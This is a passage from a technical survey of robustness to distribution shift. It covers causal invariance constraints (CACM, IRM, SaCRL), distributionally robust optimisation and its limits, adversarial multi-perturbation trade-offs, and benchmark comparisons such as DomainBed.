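Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence constraint is valid for all four relations, so any algorithm built on one will fail on some dataset. They first show that a predictor must satisfy every independence constraint that X_c satisfies, because an output that violates one must depend on A. They then construct two distributions with the same P(Y), P(A) and P(X_c) but different P(A|Y), on which the loss of a predictor that depends on A differs. The four relations have no constraint in common, so for any constraint chosen in advance, there is a dataset where X_c violates it, even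 if there is only one attribute.

The theorem matters only for useful predictors. A model that has learned nothing and gives the same output for every input satisfies all the constraints, and its loss stays the same as long as the label frequencies do.

A model can also satisfy the right constraint without being robust. Veitch and colleagues point out that the constraints apply to whole distributions, while the aim is usually to keep each prediction the same when the nuisance changes. If switching a review's tone from negative to positive raised the model's score for half of the reviews and lowered it for the other half, the distribution of scores could stay the same even though every prediction had changed. A constraint on one attribute also does nothing about unrecorded attributes.

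The theorem also assumes that X_c causes Y. In many tasks the label causes the features instead, as when a disease causes symptoms. Kaur and colleagues show in an appendix that conditioning on the label is valid for all four relations in these anticausal tasks, because the arrow from Y to X_c prevents Y from being a collider on the path to A. If domains also differ in their mix of causal features, for example because one hospital has more female patients, the algorithm has to condition on the domain too. A developer who knows that the task is anticausal can therefore use the same rule for all four relations, a considerable exception to the theorem.

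The theorem also covers only independence constraints. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) proves that ideal data augmentation works whatever the causal structure. Augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as darker and brighter versions of a retina photograph. The model becomes the best predictor that ignores the nuisance if the alterations cover every value the nuisance can take, they change nothing relevant to the label, and training forces φ to be the same for all copies. But the developer needs to know which alterations are harmless. Changing the colour of a bird in a photograph, for instance, may change the correct species label.

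### Coloured and rotated digits

To put the theory into practice, Kaur and colleagues developed Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization, or CACM. The user states how each attribute is related to the label, and the algorithm adds the corresponding penalty to the ERM loss. For a causal attribute, the penalty within each domain is

$$\lambda \sum_{y} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(\phi \mid a_i, y),\; P(\phi \mid a_j, y)\big)$$

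where a_i and a_j are two values of the attribute and λ sets the weight of the penalty. It is zero if, among examples with the same label, the representation has the same distribution for every value of the attribute.

The tests of CACM used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the model had to tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The colour version comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which introduced IRM. Colour is a causal attribute in this version, and it matches the label for 90% of images in one training domain and 80% in the other, but for only 10% in the test domain. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses shape alone can reach at most 75% accuracy. In the rotation version, the training digits are at angles of 15° and 60° and the test digits at 90°, and rotation is an independent attribute. A third version combines the colour and rotation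 shifts.

| Test accuracy | Colour | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| IRM | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| MMD | 29.7% | 62.2% | 24.1% |
| C-MMD | 29.4% | 62.3% | 32.2% |
| CACM | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

Random guessing would score about 50%. ERM does much worse than that on colour because it relies on a cue that is usually misleading in the test domain. IRM does no better than guessing, while CACM comes within five points of the maximum. On rotation, all the methods score almost the same. On the combined version, CACM is the only method in the table that beats guessing, and it does so only slightly.

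CACM also had more information, because it received the colour of every training image while the other algorithms received only the domain. C-MMD therefore compared domains with each other instead of colours, which is why it did so badly on colour despite conditioning on the label.

On small NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories, using lighting labels raised accuracy by about 7 points even with the wrong constraint, and the right constraint added another 13. Lighting was strongly associated with the category in training but not in the test domain. ERM scored 65.5%, and adding the lighting labels with the wrong constraint φ ⊥ A raised accuracy to 72.7%. Conditioning on the category raised it to 79.7%, and conditioning on both category and domain, which is correct here because the domains contain different toys, raised it to 85.4%. When Kaur and colleagues conditioned on the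 domain but not the category, accuracy fell below 40% as they increased the weight of the penalty, while accuracy with the right constraint hardly changed.

On Waterbirds, where every method had the background labels, CACM still had the best worst-group accuracy, at 84.5%, compared with 78.5% for DANN and 66.0% for ERM. All of these results are somewhat optimistic about real use, because Kaur and colleagues tuned every method on validation data that resembled the test domain. Their image experiments covered only causal and independent attributes. They tested confounding and selection on small synthetic datasets, and neither φ ⊥ A nor φ ⊥ A | Y was best on all of them.

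### Evidence from text

Veitch and colleagues had already tested a confounded case with real text. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on Amazon clothing reviews for two tasks in which a review's sentiment should not affect the prediction. The first was to predict whether readers found a review helpful. This task is causal because readers vote after reading the text, and the researchers set the voting threshold so that sentiment and helpfulness were confounded. The second was to predict whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, which is anticausal because the type of product influences what people write. Under the theory, predictions should be independent of sentiment in the causal task, and independent of sentiment given the label in the anticausal one.

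Label and sentiment agreed for 30% of the training reviews, and the researchers raised this share in a series of test sets. The accuracy of ordinary models fell steeply, and in the helpfulness task it was worse than chance once the share reached 80%. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal structure gave the most robust models, although they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data. The researchers also swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews to see whether the predictions changed. In the anticausal task, the mismatched penalty made the models more sensitive to these swaps.

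The pattern was similar on MNLI, a dataset in which models judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Contradictions in MNLI often contain words such as "not", so models learn to use these words as a shortcut. The annotators wrote each sentence to fit a given label, which makes the task anticausal. The penalty that conditioned on the label greatly improved worst-group accuracy with little loss of overall accuracy, while the unconditional penalty was no better than ordinary training.

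### When IRM is the right choice

Veitch and Kaur and their colleagues compare φ ⊥ A with φ ⊥ A | Y but do not settle when IRM's constraint is appropriate. Wang and Veitch answer that question for algorithms that observe the domain but not the nuisance. They show that if a shift changes the spurious association between nuisance and label but leaves all causal relations the same, it has one of three causal structures, each of which justifies one of the three constraints.

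| Structure | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Anticausal: the label causes the features | Eye disease diagnosed from retina photographs, taken in clinics with different lighting | $\phi \perp E \mid Y$ |
| Confounded outcome: the features cause the label, and a hidden factor affects both the label and the nuisance | Helpfulness of reviews for different products | $\phi \perp E$ |
| Confounded descendant: the input mixes causes and effects of the label | Disease predicted from a large set of medical tests | $Y \perp E \mid \phi$ |

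IRM therefore suits the confounded-descendant case, where it should find the causes of the label and ignore the effects. In anticausal tasks, it can fail if the label frequencies change. Wang and Veitch show this with a miniature version of the coloured digits, in which each input has two bits. The "shape" bit agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain. The "colour" bit agrees with it 80% to 95% of the time in four training domains and 10% of the time in the test domain. When both labels are equally common everywhere, IRM learns to use shape alone and is 75% accurate. When Wang and Veitch varied the frequency of one label from 10% to 90% across the training domains, IRM used colour as well, and its learned scores give the right answer in only 42.5% of test cases. Reweighting the examples to balance the labels in every domain restored 75% accuracy.

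The same correction does harm when the causal structure is different. Wang and Veitch made a second version in which the shape bit causes the label and the label frequencies vary because the shape frequencies do. Plain IRM reached 75%, while IRM with balanced labels learned to output zero for every input. Balancing the labels therefore changes which causal structure the method assumes, even though it looks like a technical detail. According to Wang and Veitch, people who use IRM routinely balance the labels, often without reporting it.

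IRM has other weaknesses. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the approximation of IRM that developers use in practice does not find the invariant predictor for some strengths of the shape signal. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) found that IRM did no better than ERM on coloured digits in a set-up where the label has no causes, although a model trained on greyscale images worked perfectly.

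A representation that ignores the nuisance completely may still not be robust. It is robust in the confounded-descendant case because the best predictor on top of it is the same in every domain. In the anticausal case, the loss can grow only in proportion to the change in label frequencies, which Wang and Veitch expect to be small in many applications. In the confounded-outcome case, there is no guarantee. In the earlier review example, a brief review is helpful only if it is about a book. If the share of reviews about books rises from 50% to 90%, so does the share of brief reviews that are helpful. A model trained before the change will misjudge the brief reviews even if it measures each review's detail perfectly. Kaur and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that P(Y|X_c) never changes.

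### Learning the structure from data

All of this requires the developer to know how the data came about, which often can't be learned from the data alone. Kaur and colleagues note that a statistical test can show whether an attribute is independent of the label. But telling causal, confounded and selected attributes apart is possible only under special conditions, for example if every attribute is recorded and the mix of causal features is the same in every domain. Otherwise someone has to specify each attribute's type. Kaur and colleagues argue that this is usually easier than drawing a full causal graph, since people tend to know how a dataset was collected.

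Different structures can also produce similar data. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) built covariate-shift, confounded and anticausal versions of the coloured digits. Colour follows the label to a similar degree in the covariate-shift and anticausal versions, but of these two, only the anticausal version has a P(Y|X) that changes between domains. Experts can also disagree about the structure of the same dataset. Kaur and colleagues treat the shape of a coloured digit as a cause of its label, while Wang and Veitch treat it as an effect and note that both accounts fit the two-bit version as long as the labels are balanced. The disagreement is harmless here because conditioning on the label is recommended under both accounts.

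In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) try to remove the need for this knowledge. Their algorithm, SaCRL, measures how badly the current representation violates each of the three constraints and mainly penalises the smallest violation. The idea is that a useful representation can satisfy the right constraint, but can satisfy a wrong one only by discarding information about the label. SaCRL identified the true structure in at least 95% of runs on synthetic data with 5,000 examples, and in 75% to 95% of runs on five datasets simulated from published causal networks.

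The results on images are less convincing. SaCRL chose the anticausal structure for the coloured digits in 92% of runs, but its test accuracy was 45.2%, which is higher than ERM's 27.2% but below the 50% expected from random guessing. CIRCE, which always enforces the anticausal constraint, reached only 10.3%, so having the right constraint did not guarantee good accuracy. On PACS, a set of images in different styles, SaCRL chose different structures depending on which style was held out, and a statistical test rejected all three constraints every time. With the main image network frozen, SaCRL still had the best average accuracy on PACS, at 64.3% compared with 62.2% for ERM. When Behnam and Wang trained the whole network and held out photographs, SaCRL lost this advantage, scoring 95.0% to ERM's 95.1%.

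SaCRL's guarantees still require that one of the three structures is correct, that the training domains differ enough to distinguish the structures, and that the data contain no independences except those the causal graph implies. Behnam and Wang also chose the penalty weight using accuracy on the test domain, which a developer without target labels cannot do.

Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, give up on invariance instead. They consider cases in which the domain affects the label directly, for example because hospitals use different criteria for diagnosing pneumonia. Identical patients then have different label probabilities at different hospitals, so in general no representation can satisfy Y ⊥ E | φ. Their model gives each hospital its own adjustment. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it can take the form

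$$P(Y=1 \mid x, e) = \sigma\big(\beta^\top f(x) + \gamma_e\big)$$

where σ turns a score into a probability, f(x) is a representation shared by all hospitals, and γ_e is a random number that represents hospital e's tendency to diagnose pneumonia. Training estimates how much γ_e varies between hospitals, and for a new hospital the model averages over its possible values. Slavutsky and Blei report that this outperformed invariance methods on a range of difficult tasks.

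Their approach does not require choosing among the three constraints, but it aims for good average performance across new hospitals and offers no protection against poor performance at the worst one. It assumes that new hospitals come from the same population as the training hospitals. The basic version also assumes that a hospital's effect on the label is a single number unrelated to its mix of inputs. A single number could not describe the effect of a hospital that applied different criteria only to older patients.

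## Does training for the worst case remove the need to know the shift?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) aims to protect against the worst case, which Slavutsky and Blei's model does not do. DRO is the most developed candidate for a universal method, but it is universal only if the developer can choose a good set of distributions around the training data without knowing the shift.

### Three ways to define the set

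The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}(P)} E_Q[\ell(f_\theta(X), Y)]$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters and U(P) is the set, usually called the uncertainty set or ambiguity set. If the set contains only P, the objective is the one that ERM approximates. Most versions use a ball, meaning every distribution within some distance of P, and they differ in how they measure distance.

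An f-divergence measures how far the ratio of the two distributions' densities, q/p, departs from 1:

$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = E_P[f(q/p)] \le \rho$$

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, and ρ is the radius of the ball. Every distribution in the ball is a reweighting of the source, so the ball contains only in-support shifts.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is a measure from finance that limits the weights directly. No example may count for more than 1/α times its original weight:

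$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \ell_i, \qquad 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The worst-case weighting puts all the weight on the examples with the highest losses, so conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of the data.

The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability moves under optimal transport from P to Q:

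$$d_W(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi} E_{\pi}\|z - z'\| \le r$$

where π ranges over all ways of pairing draws z from P with draws z′ from Q. This ball can include inputs that the source could never produce, such as slides slightly darker than any in the training data, as long as they are close to inputs that it could.

### Neglected groups and wrong labels

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on eight training examples and 2.0 on the other two. Its mean loss is 0.48, and its average loss over the worst 20% is 2.0. A second model has a loss of 0.6 on all ten, so both averages are 0.6. ERM selects the first model because its mean loss is lower, while CVaR with α = 20% selects the second because its average loss over the worst 20% is lower.

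If the two difficult examples are patients from a group that the hospital rarely sees, the second model, which CVaR selects, is a sensible choice. It lowers the average loss on a target made up of such patients from 2.0 to 0.6. But if the two examples are mislabelled, the first model's high loss on them may mean that its predictions were right. The second model then does worse on eight correctly labelled examples to fit two wrong labels.

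This happens with real data. *DORO* (2021) traced the unstable accuracy of DRO to outliers, on which models tend to have a high loss. *Contextures* (2025) describes the experiment on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and reoffending. Removing 1,000 examples on which an ERM model had a high loss made DRO accurate and stable, and adding wrong labels to the cleaned data made it unstable again. The training loss fell steadily throughout, so optimisation did not cause the instability.

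*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) explains that the remedy, also called DORO, drops the worst-fitting training examples at each update and applies DRO to the rest. DORO was more accurate and more stable than DRO on the original COMPAS data. In the ten-example case, however, dropping the worst two leaves eight examples with a loss of 0.1. Dropping those two is right if they are mislabelled but wrong if they are a neglected group. The losses are the same either way, so the developer needs other information to tell which is true. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) still describes sensitivity to outliers as an obstacle to using DRO and proposes a formulation that covers both a shift and corrupted training data.

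### Why the set is itself an assumption

A ball specifies the size of a shift without modelling its cause. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* that a ball large enough to cover the relevant shifts may therefore also contain shifts that cannot happen, while a smaller one may leave out relevant shifts.

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, give an example in which a model predicts disease partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test. In the source data, doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. Suppose the developer wants protection for any subpopulation that contains at least 20% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. Since 27% of healthy patients had a test and 27% of sick patients did not, the worst such subpopulation contains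 only tested healthy patients and untested sick ones, as if a hospital tested everyone who is well and nobody who is ill. Raising the minimum from 20% to 80% excludes this absurd case. But the share of healthy patients with a test can rise only to 34%, so the higher minimum also excludes a hospital that tests half of its healthy patients as a precaution.

The two-city example shows how protecting against the worst case can increase error in other cases. In the source and city A, 90% of one-bedroom flats rent for more than $2,000, while in city B only 10% do. Moving from the source to city B multiplies the weight of the cheaper flats by nine, so a CVaR set includes city B only if α is at most 1/9. With α = 1/9, the set also includes a city where every flat is above $2,000. The worst-case error is 90% for always predicting "above", 100% for always predicting "below", and 50% for a coin toss,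 so minimizing the worst-case error with DRO leads to the coin toss. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely city B is, which DRO does not factor in.

### When DRO returns the ordinary classifier

If the developer rules out coin tosses, DRO predicts "above" for every flat, as ERM does. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) showed in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that this is a general problem in classification with f-divergence balls. When the loss counts errors, ranking classifiers by worst-case error gives the same order as ranking them by average error, as long as the worst-case error is below 100%.

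Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, extended the result to CVaR, where the reason is easy to see. Every example has a loss of 0 or 1, so the worst share α contains as many errors as will fit:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\{1,\; R/\alpha\}$$

where R is the average error rate. With α = 20%, a classifier with 6% errors has a CVaR of 30%, and one with 10% errors has a CVaR of 50%. The classifier with the lowest average error therefore always has the lowest CVaR too.

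In practice, developers train with smooth losses such as cross-entropy, which reflect how confident a wrong prediction is. Hu and colleagues found that using these losses does not solve the problem. With unlimited data and no restriction on the model, DRO with the usual smooth losses has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the source. With finite data, they proved for models with a single numerical output, which includes binary classifiers, that a DRO solution is also a stationary point of an ERM problem with a steeper loss, meaning that small changes to the parameters bring no first-order improvement. The steeper loss penalises large errors more, which makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers without necessarily making its error rate more robust to shift.

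The result does not rule out benefits in regression, where developers usually train and test with the same loss. It also does not apply to randomised classifiers. Zhai and colleagues describe five classifiers, each 90% accurate, that make their errors on different examples. Each has a 10% CVaR of 1. Picking one at random for each prediction keeps the average accuracy at 90% but lowers the CVaR to 0.2, because no example has more than a one-in-five chance of being misclassified.

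Hu and colleagues blame the negative result partly on the freedom of the f-divergence ball, which allows the weight of each misclassified example to rise separately. In their alternative, the user sorts the training data into groups z and assumes a subpopulation shift, so all examples in a group gain or lose weight together. For small shifts and one common divergence, the worst-case risk becomes

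$$R + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_z p(z)\,(R_z - R)^2}$$

where R_z is the risk in group z and δ limits the size of the shift. Suppose 90% of patients belong to a group with 10% errors and 10% to a group with 50% errors. The average error is 14% and the second square root is 0.12, so with δ = 0.25 the worst case is 20%. This is the error rate when the smaller group grows from 10% to 25% of patients.

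Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on several datasets, using the labels as groups. The next table gives error rates on data like the training data and under the worst permitted change in label frequencies.

| Dataset and test | ERM | DRO | Grouped DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, ordinary | 14.3% | 15.2% | 19.3% |
| Letters, worst case | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| MNIST digits, ordinary | 10.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% |
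| MNIST digits, worst case | 14.4% | 15.9% | 13.8% |
| Satellite images, ordinary | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% |
| Satellite images, worst case | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |

Grouping helped greatly on letters, slightly on digits and not at all on satellite images, and it raised the ordinary error in all three cases. The worst-case test used the same groups and the same δ as the training, so it measured protection against a shift that the developer had correctly anticipated.

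### Building knowledge into the set

Group DRO, the method that Sagawa and colleagues developed in their work on Waterbirds, drops the limit on how far the groups' shares can move:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; E_{P_g}[\ell(f_\theta(X), Y)]$$

An average of group losses can't exceed the largest of them, so limiting the largest also limits the loss on every mixture of the groups. Group labels also help with the ten-example problem. If the two high-loss examples form their own group, its average loss is 2.0 and Group DRO concentrates on it. If they are labelling errors, one in each of two groups of five, both groups average 0.48 and neither gets priority.

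Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and it does not protect groups that nobody has defined. It also works poorly with large neural networks. Zhai and colleagues note that once a network fits every training example perfectly, no group has any training error left, so the worst-case objective no longer favours the group that will do worst on new data. Developers who have group labels can instead rebalance the groups, which is simpler.

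A developer without group labels can still restrict which variables shift. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, allow only the mix of inputs to change, or the mix of a few chosen inputs such as location. Their method, marginal DRO, first averages the loss over the possible outcomes for each input, and then takes the CVaR of those averages:

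$$\inf_{\eta}\left\{\frac{1}{\alpha}\,E_X\big[(E[\ell \mid X] - \eta)_+\big] + \eta\right\}$$

The subscript + means that negative values count as zero, and the best η is the cut-off above which losses fall in the worst share. Averaging first reduces the influence of noise. In a simulated regression, 85% of the points lie to the right of zero and have very noisy outcomes, while the 15% on the left have no noise. ERM fits the right side, with an average loss of 0.80 there and 1.0 on the left. Ordinary DRO mostly gives weight to points on the right whose losses are high by chance. Only marginal DRO finds a line that suits both sides.

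Marginal DRO assumes that P(Y|X) stays fixed. Duchi and colleagues call this assumption too optimistic when the data leave out factors that affect the outcome, so they extend the method to cover limited changes in those factors. Estimating the average loss for each input also requires either several labels per input or an assumption that this average varies smoothly between similar inputs.

In *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (2021), Singh, Joshi and colleagues start from a causal graph on which an expert marks the variables that may change. For example, the age of diabetes patients may differ between a city hospital and a rural one. Singh and colleagues also limit the size of the change, so their method considers only moderate shifts in age, whereas many causal methods would protect against any shift, however extreme. Their algorithm assumes that the data include all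 common causes and that nothing else in the graph affects the shifting variables.

Thams and colleagues describe shifts with a few adjustable numbers. In the laboratory example, the probability of a test becomes

$$P_\delta(O=1 \mid A, Y) = \sigma\big(\eta(A,Y) + \delta_0(1-Y) + \delta_1 Y\big)$$

where O = 1 means that a doctor ordered a test, A is age, Y is 1 for sick patients, η is the log-odds of a test in the source, and σ turns log-odds into a probability. Setting both δ₀ and δ₁ to 1 raises testing from 27% to 50% for healthy patients and from 73% to 88% for sick ones. An expert can keep the two numbers close together to exclude hospitals that test only healthy people.

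The method evaluates a finished model instead of training a new one. Thams and colleagues applied it to a classifier that predicts gender from synthetic face images and allowed 31 conditional probabilities to change, such as how often young women wear lipstick. The worst small shifts it found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, and a typical one lowered accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. Allowing larger shifts lowered accuracy by 23 points on average. Thams and colleagues warn that a low worst-case loss gives false confidence if the developer specified the wrong shifts.

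Other methods learn the directions of possible shifts from data. Anchor regression uses an anchor, a variable such as the season that influences the data but that nothing else in the data influences. If r is the prediction error and $\hat r_A$ is the part of it that a linear regression on the anchor can predict, the method minimises

$$E[(r - \hat r_A)^2] + \gamma\,E[\hat r_A^2]$$

With γ = 1, anchor regression is ordinary least squares. With γ = 4, it protects against shifts up to twice as large as those the anchor caused in training, in the same directions. A related method, DRIG, compares several environments and penalises extra error relative to a reference environment. Yang and colleagues stress that the worst-case guarantees for both methods assume linear causal relationships. The guarantees also don't cover shifts in directions that never appeared in training.

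Yang and colleagues also propose a method for a single source distribution. They assume that the outcome is some function of its causes plus independent noise, which implies that the causal predictor's average squared error is the same at every predicted value. Training penalises departures from this pattern. They acknowledge that the causal interpretation cannot be tested from one distribution. The method therefore relies on an assumption in place of a second source domain.

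### Trade-offs between perturbations

Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, directly tests whether one set can cover several kinds of change. Adversarial training is a form of DRO that trains on the worst permitted alteration of each example. An ℓ∞ limit on the alteration allows a tiny change to every pixel, while an ℓ1 limit restricts the total change and so allows a large change to a few pixels.

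Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that robustness to small changes in every feature and robustness to a limited total change can exclude each other. In their model, the label is +1 or −1, one strong feature usually equals the label, and many weak features each lean slightly towards it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features that each average 0.02 in the label's direction, so their sum averages 200. Changing every feature by 0.04 can move that average to −200 but hardly affects the strong feature. A total change of 2 can flip the strong feature but moves the sum of the weak ones by at most 2. A classifier must therefore rely on the strong feature to resist the first attack and on the weak features to resist the second. No classifier can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than always giving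 the same answer.

The conflict was milder on real images. Models that Tramèr and Boneh trained against several attacks usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than models trained against each attack separately. The worst result was 52% accuracy on MNIST digits with three kinds of attack, partly because training had obscured the information that the training attacks relied on without making the model robust.

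More recent work has found ways to reduce the conflict. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, studied 21 attacks, including blur, fog and snow. Fine-tuning a model on one attack at a time caused a net loss in robust accuracy when the changes were added up across all pairs of attacks. Training against small pixel changes made models more robust to most of the other attacks, but training against most of those made models more vulnerable to small pixel changes. Mixing the attacks during training worked much better, raising average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 33.5% to 51.8%. However, the starting model had trained against only one kind of attack, so the gain does not show that a joint model can match specialists.

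*S2O* (2026) improved on the previous best results for classifying CIFAR-10 images under three kinds of attack. The score counts an image only if the classifier gets it right under all three, so it cannot exceed accuracy against the most damaging one. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) still describes the gains from training against diverse threats as limited.

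### What the newest guarantees require

The strongest theoretical case for worst-case training comes from Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*. They bound how far a model's target loss exceeds the best attainable there, for ERM, Wasserstein DRO and a newer method called robust satisficing. In robust satisficing, the developer does not choose a radius but accepts a training loss τ, which is higher than the lowest possible one by an amount ε. The method then finds the model with the smallest k for which

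$$E_Q[\ell] \le \tau + k\, d_W(Q, P)$$

holds for every distribution Q, with the training data standing in for P. A small k means that the loss grows slowly as the target moves away from the source.

If d is the Wasserstein distance between source and target, the bounds contain these terms:

| Method | Effect of the shift | Cost of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | L × d | None |
| DRO with radius r | L × (d − r), or zero if r exceeds d | Λ, which grows with r |
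| Robust satisficing | k × d, with k no larger than L | ε |

L is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance in the data. Λ is the largest possible increase in the best source model's loss within the ball. All three bounds also include the difference between the best attainable source and target losses, and a sampling error that shrinks at a rate of 1/√n.

Both robust methods therefore have a smaller shift term than ERM. The guarantees assume that the data and the loss are bounded and that L is finite. L is not finite for error counts, because a tiny change in an input can flip a prediction from right to wrong. The bounds do not apply to error counts, so they do not conflict with the result of Hu and colleagues.

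A smaller shift term also doesn't guarantee a better model. In an example from Li and colleagues, the loss is |1 − xz|, the developer chooses x between 0 and 1, and z is always 1 in the source. ERM and DRO with any radius below 1 both choose x = 1, while robust satisficing with ε = 0.5 chooses x = 0.5. If z rises to 3, robust satisficing has a loss of 0.5, compared with 2 for the other methods. If z falls to 0.5, robust satisficing has a loss of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the others.

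Choosing r or ε well takes some knowledge of the shift. The comparison by Li and colleagues favours DRO when the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can be better when the developer knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size.

Li and colleagues tested this with a simulated shop that orders two products before knowing the demand. When only the size of the shift was known, DRO tended to have lower costs than ERM, though not for every direction of shift, while robust satisficing did worse than ERM overall. They still had to restrict the kind of shift, allowing only changes in the average demand for each product, because DRO reduces to ERM for this cost function when Wasserstein shifts are unrestricted.

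## What happened when many methods were tested on many shifts?

Researchers also compare methods by experiment, because a guarantee for one set of distributions is weak evidence of how a method will perform under the shifts that occur in practice. Between 2019 and 2023, several groups tested large numbers of methods side by side. Their results shaped the debate over universal methods, and newer comparisons on video, sensor and control tasks extend that debate.

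### A strong showing for ordinary training

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of domain generalisation algorithms, usually reporting gains over ERM, but they had used different datasets, networks and tuning methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare such algorithms under equal conditions. Its first version covered ERM and eight other algorithms, including IRM, Group DRO, DANN, CORAL and MMD, on seven image datasets. Within each dataset, they held out each domain in turn as the target and trained models on the others. They tested each algorithm with 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, which are values set before training, such as the weight of a penalty. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

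ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy on the unseen domains. CORAL, the most accurate of the other methods, averaged 67.2%, and Group DRO averaged 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared ERM with the best published results on four datasets, and ERM did better on all four. They suspected this was due to a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation.

In six of the seven datasets in the average, the images look different from one domain to another, but the relation between image and label is probably the same. That relation depends on the domain only in the coloured digits, and a method that helps only on that dataset can't raise the average much.

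The result on the coloured digits also depends on how hyperparameters are chosen. A developer without target labels has to choose them by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. With this rule, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%, averaged over every choice of target domain. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose by accuracy on the target domain instead, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. A likely reason is that a model that ignores colour loses accuracy on the training domains, where colour is informative, so a developer using the first rule would reject the settings under which IRM works.

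On every dataset except the digits, the ERM baseline also included a guess about what differs between domains, because all the methods trained on images that were randomly cropped, flipped, recoloured and sometimes turned grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features, because a model that sees the same objects in many colours learns not to rely on colour.

### Robustness to artificial changes rarely carried over

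Taori and colleagues asked whether training against artificial changes also protects against natural ones. They tested 204 models that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and 86 of these models used training or architectures meant to improve robustness. The artificial changes included 38 corruptions, such as blur and simulated snow, and several adversarial attacks. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, a new test set that some of the same researchers had earlier collected in the same way as the original.

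Effective robustness to the corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was close to zero (−0.05). Both correlations use averages over many artificial changes, so robustness to a particular corruption could still predict robustness to a particular natural shift.

Adversarially trained models did better on one kind of natural shift that resembles their training. Taori and colleagues took sets of neighbouring video frames, which look nearly identical to a person, and scored each model on its worst frame in each set. The adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. But their accuracy on the worst frames averaged 8.5 and 0.7 points lower than that of comparable ordinary models.

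Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, tested a shift in which whole subgroups are missing from the training data. They merged ImageNet's narrow classes into broader ones and divided the narrow classes between training and test data. For example, a model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognise Dalmatians as dogs. Human annotators, who saw grouped example images but not the groups' names, lost little accuracy on the new subgroups, while models lost more than 30% in most cases.

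Santurkar and colleagues then tried adversarial training, random noise, erasing patches, and stylised training, which repaints images so that texture is a poor guide to their class. Models kept only a share of their source accuracy on the target data, and none of these methods raised that share by more than a few percentage points. When they retrained the last layer of each network on target data, adversarially trained models recovered especially well, but stylised models did consistently worse than ordinary ones. They suggest that texture may be an important feature for these tasks. If so, stylised training protects a model against changes in texture but removes a cue it needs to recognise new breeds.

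### Why training on noise can hurt in fog

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explained one such reversal. Earlier work had found that training on images with random noise made classifiers more accurate on noisy and blurred images but less accurate on images with fog or altered contrast.

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves carry gradual changes in brightness over large areas, and high-frequency waves carry edges, grain and fine texture. A network can use either to classify images. When Yin and colleagues removed nearly all the fine detail from ImageNet photographs, leaving blobs of colour, a network still classified more than 30% of them correctly. Another network reached 50% accuracy from fine detail that a person can hardly see.

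Most of the energy in natural images is at low frequencies, while random noise has equal energy at all frequencies. Noise therefore obscures fine detail much more than gradual variation. A network trained on noisy images learns to ignore fine detail and depend on gradual variation, which fog and contrast changes disturb.

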